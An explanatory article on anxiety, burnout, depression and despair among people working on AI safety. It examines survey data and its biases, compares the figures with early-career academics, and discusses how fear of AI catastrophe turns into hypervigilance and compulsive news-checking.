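# Anxiety, burnout and despair in the AI safety community

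## The community, its expectations and the kinds of distress it reports

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, policy staff, organisers, students and online writers who work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them report anxiety, exhaustion or hopelessness that they connect with the work. They have discussed this openly since at least the spring of 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, published an essay arguing that people should aim to die with dignity because survival was unlikely. Other members responded with accounts of how they kept going, and *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) gathered many of these into a guide. (The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.) The distress also matters to people outside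 the community because governments and AI companies take its advice about how dangerous the technology is, and fear or fatigue may affect that advice.

### Who belongs to it

AI safety developed largely outside universities, and most academics considered it fringe until recently. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's best-known researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field. His readers became the core of the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason well, and many of them worry about AI.

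Much of the money and many of the staff in AI safety came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. EA began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and later made the risk of extinction from AI one of its top priorities. Its best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI between January 2024 and the time of Transformer's article.

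Some members work as safety researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. They can study those models directly but need the company's permission to publish. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which measures what frontier models can do, give their staff more freedom but depend on donors. Other members work at universities or at government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some work alone on grants, and others study the subject in their spare time and hope for a job. Newcomers often enter the field through fellowships, short training programmes that pair them with a mentor. Applications to one of these, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

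People move between these places. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR later split off, and then became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards. Transformer reported that in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where the field clusters, colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. The people a member in trouble would confide in may therefore also have a say in her next grant.

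Nobody has a firm count of the whole community. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found the equivalent of 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, and both numbers were growing by about 30% a year. A count of organisations leaves out students, independent researchers and online writers, and it quickly goes out of date. In the summer of 2026, for example, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, joined its advisory panel. Gowers (2026) explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and that until recently climate change had been his "anxiety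 of choice".

### What members expect

People in the AI safety community use two numbers as shorthand for their views on AI. Their p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their timelines are their estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Stated values of p(doom) cover nearly the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic from outside the community, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some figures from inside the labs are higher than Amodei's, but they are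 reported second-hand. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites about 50%, with no timeframe, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Some of these figures give the chance that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They also cover different periods, which are easily misreported. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. Her broader complaint, that a percentage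 lends false authority to a guess, has support from Hinton himself, who told CNN that anyone giving such a number is reporting a gut feeling. This is a serious objection to using p(doom) in policy, but it matters less for understanding distress, because a sincere belief can keep someone awake whether or not it rests on a calculation.

Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on who is asked. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 of them gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question, which people at a Harvard event on the subject answered before it began. Two years of rapid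 progress and the change of wording may account for some of the gap, but self-selection probably accounts for a good deal of it. The AI safety community selects for concern far more strongly than a public lecture does.

Even so, many members do not expect catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is 15% thinks humanity will probably avoid it, but works on the problem because a 15% chance of losing everything is intolerable. Gowers illustrates this reasoning by calculating that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Some members have written against gloom. The guide by Scammell and DivineMango includes an essay by Zac Hatfield-Dodds on concrete reasons for hope. Another post in the guide compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and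 concludes that such a risk need not change anyone's life plan very much.

Timelines vary as widely, and in November 2026 some of them shortened abruptly. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responded with a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. A Chinese news report,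 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), says he wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger when he shared the new forecast. Christiano said in an interview that AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) relayed that prediction in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, which also includes a section on the many people who disagree.

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 are at the far end of the range. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines matching humans at every task was 2047, though the field has moved quickly since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out how much such dates depend on the question. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, a closely related milestone, the median moved by more than 69 years. A newcomer who asks how much time is left can therefore hear anything from "a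 year" to "a century" from people who know the subject.

### Anxiety, burnout, depression and despair

Members use the words for distress loosely. In June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed the strain of this work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA. Reporting on a survey, he said that burnout "can mean different things to different people", from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. These differences make survey answers hard to interpret.

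Anxiety is fear about what may happen, accompanied by worry and bodily tension. It is a normal and often useful response to threat. It can develop into hypervigilance, a state of constant alertness in which a person has trouble resting and repeatedly checks for bad news. An anxiety disorder is a clinical diagnosis. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires excessive worry on most days for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control, have several symptoms such as poor sleep or muscle tension, and suffer or function markedly worse as a result. "Excessive" is hard to judge when the worry is about AI, because a clinician has to decide how much worry is proportionate to a danger whose size experts dispute.

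Burnout has a narrower meaning. The World Health Organization defines it as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress which nobody has managed successfully. It has three components:

- exhaustion;
- growing mental distance from the job, or cynicism about it;
- a sense of being ineffective and achieving little.

The WHO classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition and applies the term only to work, whereas depression also affects the rest of life. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least two weeks of low mood or loss of interest in nearly everything, along with other symptoms such as changes in sleep, appetite or concentration.

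No diagnostic manual lists despair as a condition of its own. Here it means the settled belief that nothing one can do will prevent the feared outcome, and the loss of motivation that follows. A person can have a high p(doom) without despairing. Gowers's sum depends on how far the work moves the probability, not on its starting level, so someone at 90% still has good reason to work if she thinks her research might bring the figure down to 89%. Despair can also occur at a lower p(doom), since someone at 20% may have given up because he thinks nobody will ever listen.

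Suppose a researcher named Ruth tests new models at a London nonprofit. A lab releases a stronger model, and she sleeps badly for two nights, then writes a good report. She has been anxious, but no clinician would call it a disorder. If the worry filled most days from January to July, and she could no longer concentrate or finish a report, she might well meet the criteria for an anxiety disorder, even if she still believed in the work and thought it could succeed.

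Now suppose that Ruth's p(doom) is 3% and she hardly thinks about extinction. After a year of testing to other people's release dates, she wakes up tired, makes sour jokes about the reports and doubts that they achieve anything, yet she is good company on a walking holiday. That is burnout with very little fear. Depression could begin even in a year when work was going well, and she would lose pleasure in food, friends and music too. If she were in despair, she might look perfectly healthy. She has concluded that the labs will not stop and that no report will change their minds, so she resigns, moves nearer to her sister and sleeps soundly. In real people these states overlap and one can bring on another, but the differences matter in practice. A month's rest might relieve Ruth's burnout, but it would not change her mind about the labs.

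### Where the evidence comes from

Surveys are the only attempt to count the people affected. Greenberg's team ran one that drew between about 60 and 110 answers, depending on the question. The respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field, and they included people who work on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. Few appeared to have a clinical disorder, although most found the work psychologically hard. It is unclear whom the respondents represent, because distressed people may be keener than others to answer a questionnaire about distress, and people who have already left the community may never see it. Nobody can correct for these biases without a reliable count of the community.

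In personal posts, people explain in their own words how a belief turned into a feeling, which tick-box surveys can't capture. The accounts collected by Scammell and DivineMango differ widely. A writer using the name Valentine argues that much LessWrong discussion of AI risk is an addictive way of covering bodily and emotional pain with intense thought, while John Wentworth finds the difficulty of the problem attractive. But people who post have chosen to do so, often where possible colleagues and funders can read them, and the collection, as a guide to coping, favours writers who have found some way to cope. Most of the posts also date from 2022 and early 2023, when AI models were far weaker and the feared events seemed further off.

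Therapists can compare many clients and follow them over time. For the June episode, host Luisa Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency among their clients. Those clients all sought help, so the therapists cannot say how common that state is among people who did not. Confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking the cases, and only Rodriguez's summary of what the therapists told her is public.

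Journalists can question several people about the same event and protect those who would never write under their own names, but they tend to favor striking cases. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, his thread soon dominated headlines and cable news, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts. Less dramatic distress, such as that of a colleague who drops to four days a week because she cannot sleep, doesn't make the news. Funding can also complicate the reporting. Transformer, which published one of the fullest accounts of the community's closeness, discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

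## How common the distress is: what surveys found

The newest figures on distress come from the survey by Greenberg's team, and much of what people now say about the community's mental health goes back to them. The team showed respondents a list of psychological problems and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent ticked six. Greenberg gave 80,000 Hours these shares:

| Problem | Share who ticked it | Range allowing for sampling error |
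|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Imposter syndrome (a lasting fear of being less able than colleagues think) | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death (one's own or other people's) | 22% | 13–31% |

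The number of answers varied by question because some questions were optional and some people didn't finish the survey. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the sample at about 80 people, and the ranges in the right-hand column assume 80 answers to each question.

The team also asked how these problems affected people's work. Of the respondents, 52% said the problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Those answers are compatible with Greenberg's impression that very few respondents had a clinical disorder, though he gave no number. For example, a policy researcher who checks her messages at midnight, doubts that she deserves her job and worries about Thursday's briefing could report three problems while being far from meeting the criteria for a diagnosis.

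Some of the survey's answer options were very broad. Greenberg described the 59% as people with "some experience with burnout", which might include someone who burned out briefly four years ago and has been fine since. "Anxiety or worry" around work would also describe many people in other professions. Hopelessness and depression shared one option because they often go together, so the survey cannot show how common despair is. At most 29% of respondents felt hopeless about the future, and the true share could be much lower if many of them chose that option for depression alone.

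People also tick problems on a list that they would not have mentioned otherwise. Fear of death was ticked by 22% of respondents, but only about 9% brought it up when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. Similarly, 32% ticked loneliness and 28% ticked relationship trouble, but only about 13% raised either one unprompted. People who write freely probably stop after the one or two worst things, whereas ticking another box takes little effort. The percentages in the table therefore show how many respondents had a problem at all, but are a poor guide to how many suffered badly from it. Greenberg said that the most common problems were not necessarily the most severe.

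The survey was also better at detecting harm than benefit. When the team asked how hard the work had been on respondents' mental health, the answer options ranged from "not at all" to "a lot", and a couple of people complained that they couldn't say it had helped. Their main problem had been hopelessness, which had largely gone away once they had something to do about the danger. Other respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. Nobody knows how many more would have reported an improvement if the question had allowed it.

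Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety. Researchers who test language models and campaigners who watch slaughterhouse footage may both feel guilty about taking a weekend off, but the two groups are unlikely to have the same troubles at the same rates.

### Sampling error and response bias

If Greenberg's team had picked 80 people at random from everyone in the field, the share who were burnt out could still have differed by chance from the share in the whole field. The usual margin of error for the burnout result would be about 11 percentage points either way, meaning that about 95 out of 100 such samples would give a result within roughly that distance of the truth. To calculate it, statisticians would multiply the share who said yes (0.59) by the share who said no (0.41), divide by 80 and take the square root, which gives 0.055, then multiply by 1.96.

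Even if respondents had been chosen at random, the true burnout rate could be anywhere between 48% and 70%. The order of imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety in the table is not meaningful, because their rates lie within six points of one another. The gap between trouble switching off (68%) and fear of death (22%) is far too wide to be due to chance.

But the respondents weren't chosen at random. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to a survey about "the psychological challenges of various kinds related to working on high-impact problems", and people with no such challenges had little reason to click on it. The resulting error, called response bias, can easily be larger than the sampling error.

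In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 420 have had burnout and 580 have not. The subject interests the first group more, so 10% of them answer a survey about it, compared with 5% of the others. The survey gets 42 answers from people who have had burnout and 29 from people who have not. The burnout rate among respondents is therefore 42 out of 71, or 59%, when the true rate is 42%. In general, if a share p of the field has the problem and those people are r times as likely to answer as the others, the rate among respondents will be rp / (rp + 1 − p).

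The bias could also run the other way, since exhausted people may ignore surveys. If burnout made people half as likely to answer, a true rate of about 74% would show up as 59%. Together, these two fairly mild assumptions put the possible burnout rate anywhere from 42% to 74%, before allowing for sampling error. Surveying more people, say 8,000 respondents, would shrink the sampling error to about one point but leave the response bias just as large.

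The first kind of bias seems more likely here, given how the invitation described the survey. Clearer Thinking took some sensible precautions by keeping the answers anonymous, offering a five-minute version, and welcoming people who had left this kind of work. But few people who had left were likely to see an invitation on a forum for effective altruists.

Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, tried a more neutral approach a few months earlier. Its *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) invites anyone who engages with EA, "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". That should attract more contented people, although the title still mentions mental health and the form takes 15 minutes. Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre (2026) said in *How Are EAs Really Doing?* that the results would come out in April or May,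 but none seem to have appeared by December.

A single small survey can't settle how many people in these communities are burnt out, since surveys have conflicted even on which causes they favour, a much less sensitive subject. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio asked about 250 active effective altruists which causes they found promising, and the respondents put global health and animal welfare ahead of AI risk. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, which runs the large EA Survey, replied with his own data. It included more than 500 people employed at EA organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause, and both groups gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. Part of the conflict may come from the wording, because AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while Moss asked how far people would prioritise it.

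### Earlier surveys

The only survey of loneliness specifically among people in AI safety dates from 2024 and covers Australia and New Zealand. A local organiser interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and noticed that many of the conversations were rather sad. The organiser then used the interviews to write a questionnaire about obstacles to a career in AI safety, which 37 people filled in. Two of the questions were on mental health. One was about how often people had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing such a career. Of the 36 who answered, two said always, 12 often, 12 sometimes, seven rarely and three never. The other was about low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, which 83% experienced at least sometimes.

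Of the respondents, 72% felt lonely at least sometimes, and 39% felt lonely often or always. The second figure is close to the 32% in Greenberg's survey. People probably tick a box marked "loneliness" only when they feel lonely fairly often, so the two surveys may agree better than their headline figures suggest.

Fear of AI probably had little to do with it, though. Twenty of the 37 respondents did not yet work in AI safety but hoped to. On a scale from 0 to 5, the obstacles that respondents rated highest were the shortage of well-paid local jobs (3.11) and the lack of a mentor (3.03). Someone who keeps applying for jobs on another continent has good reason to feel lonely and unsure of himself, whatever he thinks about extinction. The 72% is also based on only 36 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points, again assuming a random sample.

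AE Studio also surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 of them, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. The company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. That reward presumably appealed equally to researchers who were distressed and those who weren't, so distress should have had less influence on who answered.

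The questions covered personality and opinions, not whether people were in distress. The alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry, sadness and other negative emotions easily. If the field attracts worriers, some of its members would have been anxious in any job. Greenberg says he has had what he calls a worrier's brain all his life. But the comparison with the general population was rough. Berg and his co-authors took their general-population figures from the paper that had tested the personality scales. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and 84% were men. Young adults tend to score higher on neuroticism than older ones, and men lower than women, so it is hard to tell what a comparison matched for age and sex would have shown.

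In 2024, the company asked alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about the community's views. On average, respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before human-level AI arrived than they expected their colleagues to be. Most also did not expect human-level AI within five years, but guessed that the community did. Because researchers overestimated their colleagues' pessimism, a newcomer who adopted what seemed to be the general view could easily have ended up more pessimistic than most of the people around her. Forecasts of the time left until human-level AI have shortened a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

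Surveys of effective altruists are larger but even older, and they cover many people who have nothing to do with AI. In 2018 Danica Willbanks surveyed 303 effective altruists about mental health, and 71% either had a diagnosis of a mental disorder or believed they had one. The analysts concluded that either EA or the survey attracted people with mental disorders, but could not tell which. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* therefore warns readers not to take its point estimates at face value. A follow-up survey drew 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. *2021 EA mental health survey results* explains that the survey's designers wanted to learn about the experiences of people who struggle, so its percentages don't show how many effective altruists do.

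The general EA Survey, which people take for many reasons, had less worrying results. The 2022 survey included a question on whether EA had affected respondents' mental health. About 37% said that EA had improved it, 36% that it had stayed about the same and 16% that it had got worse. Most of the rest were unsure. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, reviewed this evidence in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*. The team considers the 2022 survey the most representative source, but accepts that it probably misses people who left EA after a bad experience.

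In the 2022 results, respondents who focused on the long-term future, as most of those worried about AI did, reported about the same effect as those who focused on present-day causes such as poverty. The most engaged members were more likely than others to report a change in either direction, so heavy involvement seems to have been good for some people and bad for others. But the question was hard to answer because it asked people to compare their lives with how they might otherwise have gone. AI was also much less capable in 2022, and far fewer people expected it to transform the world within a year or two.

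The surveys presented as being about mental health found a lot of distress, while the one that people took for other reasons found rather little harm. Response bias would produce this pattern. It can't be the whole explanation, because the surveys' questions differed, but it is a reason to suspect that Greenberg's figures are too high for the field as a whole.

### Comparisons with other people

Even an accurate figure would not show whether AI safety is an unusually distressing field, because many people outside the field also report poor mental health. ASIS International's *Flourishing, Languishing, or Struggling?* summarises a 2026 survey in which the insurance company AXA questioned 19,000 people in 18 countries. AXA classed 46% of them as languishing or struggling, six percentage points more than in 2022. That figure is not comparable with Greenberg's, because AXA used different questions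 and a different scoring system.

A proper test would compare members of the community with people of the same age, sex, country and education who do something else. As far as the community health team knew, nobody had done this even for effective altruists in general. The closest comparison comes from an August 2026 forum discussion of Greenberg's figures, in which one participant, with the help of an OpenAI model, looked up similar figures for PhD students and postdocs, who are also young, ambitious and prone to working long hours.

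| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% had anxiety or worry | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder in one study, 17% in another |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 26.5% had symptoms of a depressive disorder in one study, 24% in another |
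| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over mental health concerns linked to work |

Few of the rows compare equivalent measures, although the columns look similar. A student with few other concerns can rank work–life balance among his top five without having any trouble switching off from work. Having "frequent" imposter thoughts is a stricter criterion than ticking a box, so the real gap may be smaller than the one between 60% and 42%, or may not exist. The figure for loneliness comes from 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the Covid pandemic, when legal restrictions limited social contact.

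People in AI safety may be less anxious than PhD students. A pooled analysis of nine studies with 15,626 PhD students found that 17% had clinically significant anxiety symptoms. The fair comparison is with the "very few" respondents who seemed to Greenberg to have a disorder, rather than the 54% who ticked "anxiety or worry". If "very few" means one in twenty, his respondents were considerably healthier than PhD students, but that figure is a guess because the actual number is missing.

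The last row is the closest match because both questions tied thoughts of leaving to mental health. The academic figure comes from a survey of about 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*. Greenberg's 45% has a margin of error of about 11 points and includes people who only thought of cutting back, so the data do not show that either group is more inclined to leave. *Nature*'s respondents also chose to take part, and unhappy postdocs may have been more likely to do so.

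People in the discussion also disagreed about what similar rates would mean. The participant who collected the figures thought they pointed to ordinary causes such as long hours and competition for status, and suspected that members of the community found it flattering to blame the special importance of their work. Another participant replied that academia has poor pay and too few jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. This participant argued that if people in AI safety are just as unhappy, something else must be the cause, and the risk of catastrophe is an obvious candidate. The first participant answered that many people in AI safety do not have secure jobs either.

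The table is not enough to support either argument, because two groups can have the same rate of burnout for entirely different reasons. Separating the causes would require comparing people within AI safety, for example those with permanent posts and those on short grants, or those with a high p(doom) and those with a low one. Greenberg did not report any such breakdown. The comparison does mean, though, that anyone who says AI safety workers suffer unusually badly has to explain why the figures for ordinary postdocs look so similar.

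### The estimate of lost output

The member who started the same discussion asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to estimate how much productivity the field was losing to poor mental health. It estimated the loss at 6% to 7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. After skimming the model's report, he found the estimate fairly reasonable, though his own guess was higher. Based on arithmetic he called fake, he suggested that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point.

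Greenberg's 52% is weak support for an estimate involving that much money. It is the share of respondents who thought their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and nobody measured how much work they actually failed to do. Any estimate of lost output therefore has to assume that amount. If those people lose 6% of their output on average and everyone else loses nothing, the field loses about 3%. If they lose 25%, the field loses 13%. Changing this one assumption reproduces the model's entire range. If people with problems were also twice as likely to respond, the true share would be closer to 35%, and these estimates would shrink by about a third.

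Rethink Wellbeing states that 74% of effective altruists with poor mental health have unmet needs, and that this could cut productivity by up to 35%. The 35% is a maximum and seems to apply only to people who are struggling, so it does not contradict an average loss of 6% or 7% across a whole workforce. Rethink Wellbeing also runs a programme to treat the problem, so it has a reason to choose the larger of two plausible figures.

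Another member raised a problem that better data on working hours would not solve. The belief that the stakes are enormous makes people anxious, but it also leads them to leave good careers for AI safety and to work very hard once they arrive. An estimate of lost output compares the present workforce with an imaginary one that is just as driven but much calmer. Some people are certainly both driven and calm, but nobody has shown how many of the others could be.

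## How expecting catastrophe turns into daily anxiety

Greenberg's survey recorded how people felt on the day they filled it in, not how they came to feel that way. Luisa Rodriguez spoke to therapists for the 80,000 Hours episode, and by her account some of their clients had followed a similar course. Learning about the risk was exciting at first. Later they lived in a low-grade state of emergency, which could bring hypervigilance, compulsive checking of news sites and X, and a feeling that they must not slow down.

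Rodriguez's summary is the only source for this sequence, and nobody has followed a group of newcomers to see how many go through it. The individual steps are easier to believe, because they resemble what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

### From excitement to a standing emergency

Rodriguez had felt the excitement herself. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she had a chance to help. She also found the ideas as enjoyable as good science fiction, though this was awkward to admit. Greenberg thought her reaction was common and had little to do with AI. Special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive in any field, and it brings a sense of purpose and a group of people who share it. Those rewards keep a newcomer reading and going to meetings, where much of the talk is about how everyone might die.

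In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner who writes as Tobes (2024) describes coming to dread AI over several years, without an initial high. In 2017 a Google DeepMind researcher told him on a country walk that human-level AI was coming soon, and he didn't really believe it. A year later he listened to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* while cycling round Richmond Park, but he was more worried about sunburn than about AI. He began to feel dread in February 2023, when OpenAI was advancing quickly and he was reading post after post about timelines and p(doom). Most mornings he looked out over the rooftops of East London and pictured swarms of killer drones. He felt "just a dull empty sense that there is no future".

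Tobes acknowledges that his dread may have had other causes. It was midwinter, he had always tended towards anxious thoughts, and he had not yet found further funding for the project that supported him. He had also known the main arguments for almost five years, so they alone can't explain why the dread began that winter. He wrote the account from memory, which he rates as so-so.

Once such anxiety begins, little happens to end it. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash has a pounding heart for a few minutes, then sees that the road is clear and calms down. Someone who expects a catastrophe at an unknown date gets no such signal, because an uneventful day looks the same whether the danger is imaginary or eighteen months away. If they work in the field, their job also reminds them of the danger every morning.

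Greenberg explained that hypervigilance prepares a person for drastic action. This is useful for a short time but unhealthy when it becomes permanent, and it can even disrupt digestion. Most AI safety jobs involve very little drastic action, so researchers can be physically ready to flee while doing desk work such as correcting a spreadsheet. Checking the news is probably tempting because it is always possible and feels like doing something about the threat.

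### Why checking the news prolongs the fear

Checking the news can relieve anxiety, but only for a few minutes. Suppose someone lies in bed wondering whether a lab has released an alarming new model. She picks up her phone, finds nothing and relaxes. Because checking removed an unpleasant feeling, she is more likely to do it again the next time the feeling comes, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. An hour later her information is out of date, and she starts wondering again. If she had found bad news, she would have had a new reason to keep checking.

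Greenberg illustrated the longer-term effect with a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Repeated exposure usually reduces a fear, but his hasn't lessened. Before each trip he constantly checks the weather reports, and he cancels unless conditions are perfect. Each safe landing teaches him only that flying is safe if he has checked obsessively, and he never finds out what would happen if he hadn't. Similarly, someone who reads every alarming post about AI may think she is facing her fear when she is mostly practising the habit that maintains it.

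Rodriguez pointed out an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that flying is safe, while people in AI safety have reasons to think that advanced AI isn't. She answered that following every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg added that at least 97% of the time, people who check an article are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He was plainly guessing at the number, but he reasonably asked why such readers weren't upset a minute earlier, when they already knew that AI was changing fast.

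Some news does matter, especially to people whose job is to respond to it. Forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, August 2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had pushed back their dates for superintelligent AI. By November 2026 they had shortened their timelines again. A person who followed every revision in between would have had several bouts of relief and fright, most of which would have made no difference to her work that week.

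Greenberg's remedy is to choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. For general news he subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, and on many days he doesn't read it. He compared this to keeping a single reliable to-do list, which people can stop rehearsing in their heads once they trust it. Ruth, the imaginary model tester, needs to know when a lab releases a new model. She could stay off X on Saturday night, learn about the release from a colleague's message on Monday morning, and miss nothing.

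Checking also spoils rest, because many people open social media to unwind. They put down a worrying report, scroll through worrying posts and return to work no calmer. Greenberg advises replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as walking the dog or ringing a friend. He says replacing it with useful work fails because the person still hasn't rested.

Many people find that hard to accept. One respondent to his survey wrote that because the need in the world is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Rodriguez had always explained her long hours by the good they did, but on reflection she admitted she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to see her as a good student. Socializing may not help either. On visits to the San Francisco Bay Area, Greenberg has been to social events where he couldn't have a conversation that wasn't about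 AI.

### Ivanov's six patterns

The therapists' sequence is mainly about fear, but people who work on AI safety also seek therapy for other reasons. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov (2023), in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, described six patterns that he had noticed among such clients, each with a short case:

- Alex, an engineer at a company that fights ageing, believes AI will either destroy humanity or stop ageing without his help. He quits, and wonders whether he should still invest, exercise or floss his teeth.
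- Bella, an anxious person, doesn't know whether advanced AI is one year away or five, and feels that she can do nothing about it.
- Chang studies the inner workings of AI models at a lab, but lives far from the places where the field gathers. He constantly checks what AI safety influencers are posting, and feels alienated when his family shows only mild interest at his aunt's birthday party.
- Dmitry, an undergraduate, neglects everything except AI safety until he burns out, and then becomes depressed because he can't work on it.
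- Ezra, a recent graduate, thinks everyone else in the field is brilliant. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay his bills.
- Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for extinction risk solid. Many leading researchers dismiss them, so she wonders whether she is overreacting.

Ivanov does not say how closely these people resemble real clients. Their names run in alphabetical order, so he presumably invented at least the names, and therapists usually alter or merge cases to protect confidentiality. The six cases are best read as illustrations of one therapist's impressions. He ends the post by offering his services to readers.

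Little of the list concerns extinction directly. Alex and Bella suffer from the prospect of a transformed or ruined world, but Chang is lonely, Dmitry overworks, Ezra needs a job and Francesca doubts her own judgement. A therapist who assumed that all six were terrified of AI would misunderstand most of them. One reader with no involvement in AI safety commented that they had every problem on the list. Ivanov replied that the problems were not unique to the field, but he saw them far more often in his AI safety clients than in his others.

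### When weighing the evidence does not help

Bella's therapist treats her fear as irrational. This makes her more anxious, since she now feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her.

The therapist may simply be using cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a standard method that treats anxiety partly by testing the thoughts behind it. In Greenberg's example, a patient is upset because a friend hasn't answered a text. The therapist asks what thought lies behind the feeling, and the patient says "maybe my friend doesn't like me anymore". They go through the evidence for and against this. Perhaps the friend was warm last week and is always slow to reply. The patient usually feels better, because the fear was exaggerated.

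A person who works on AI safety may have spent years studying the evidence and still think the danger is real. If a therapist asks her to go through it again, she learns nothing new and has to revisit every frightening detail. If the therapist knows less about the subject than she does, she may also win the argument over whether the danger is real, which won't comfort her.

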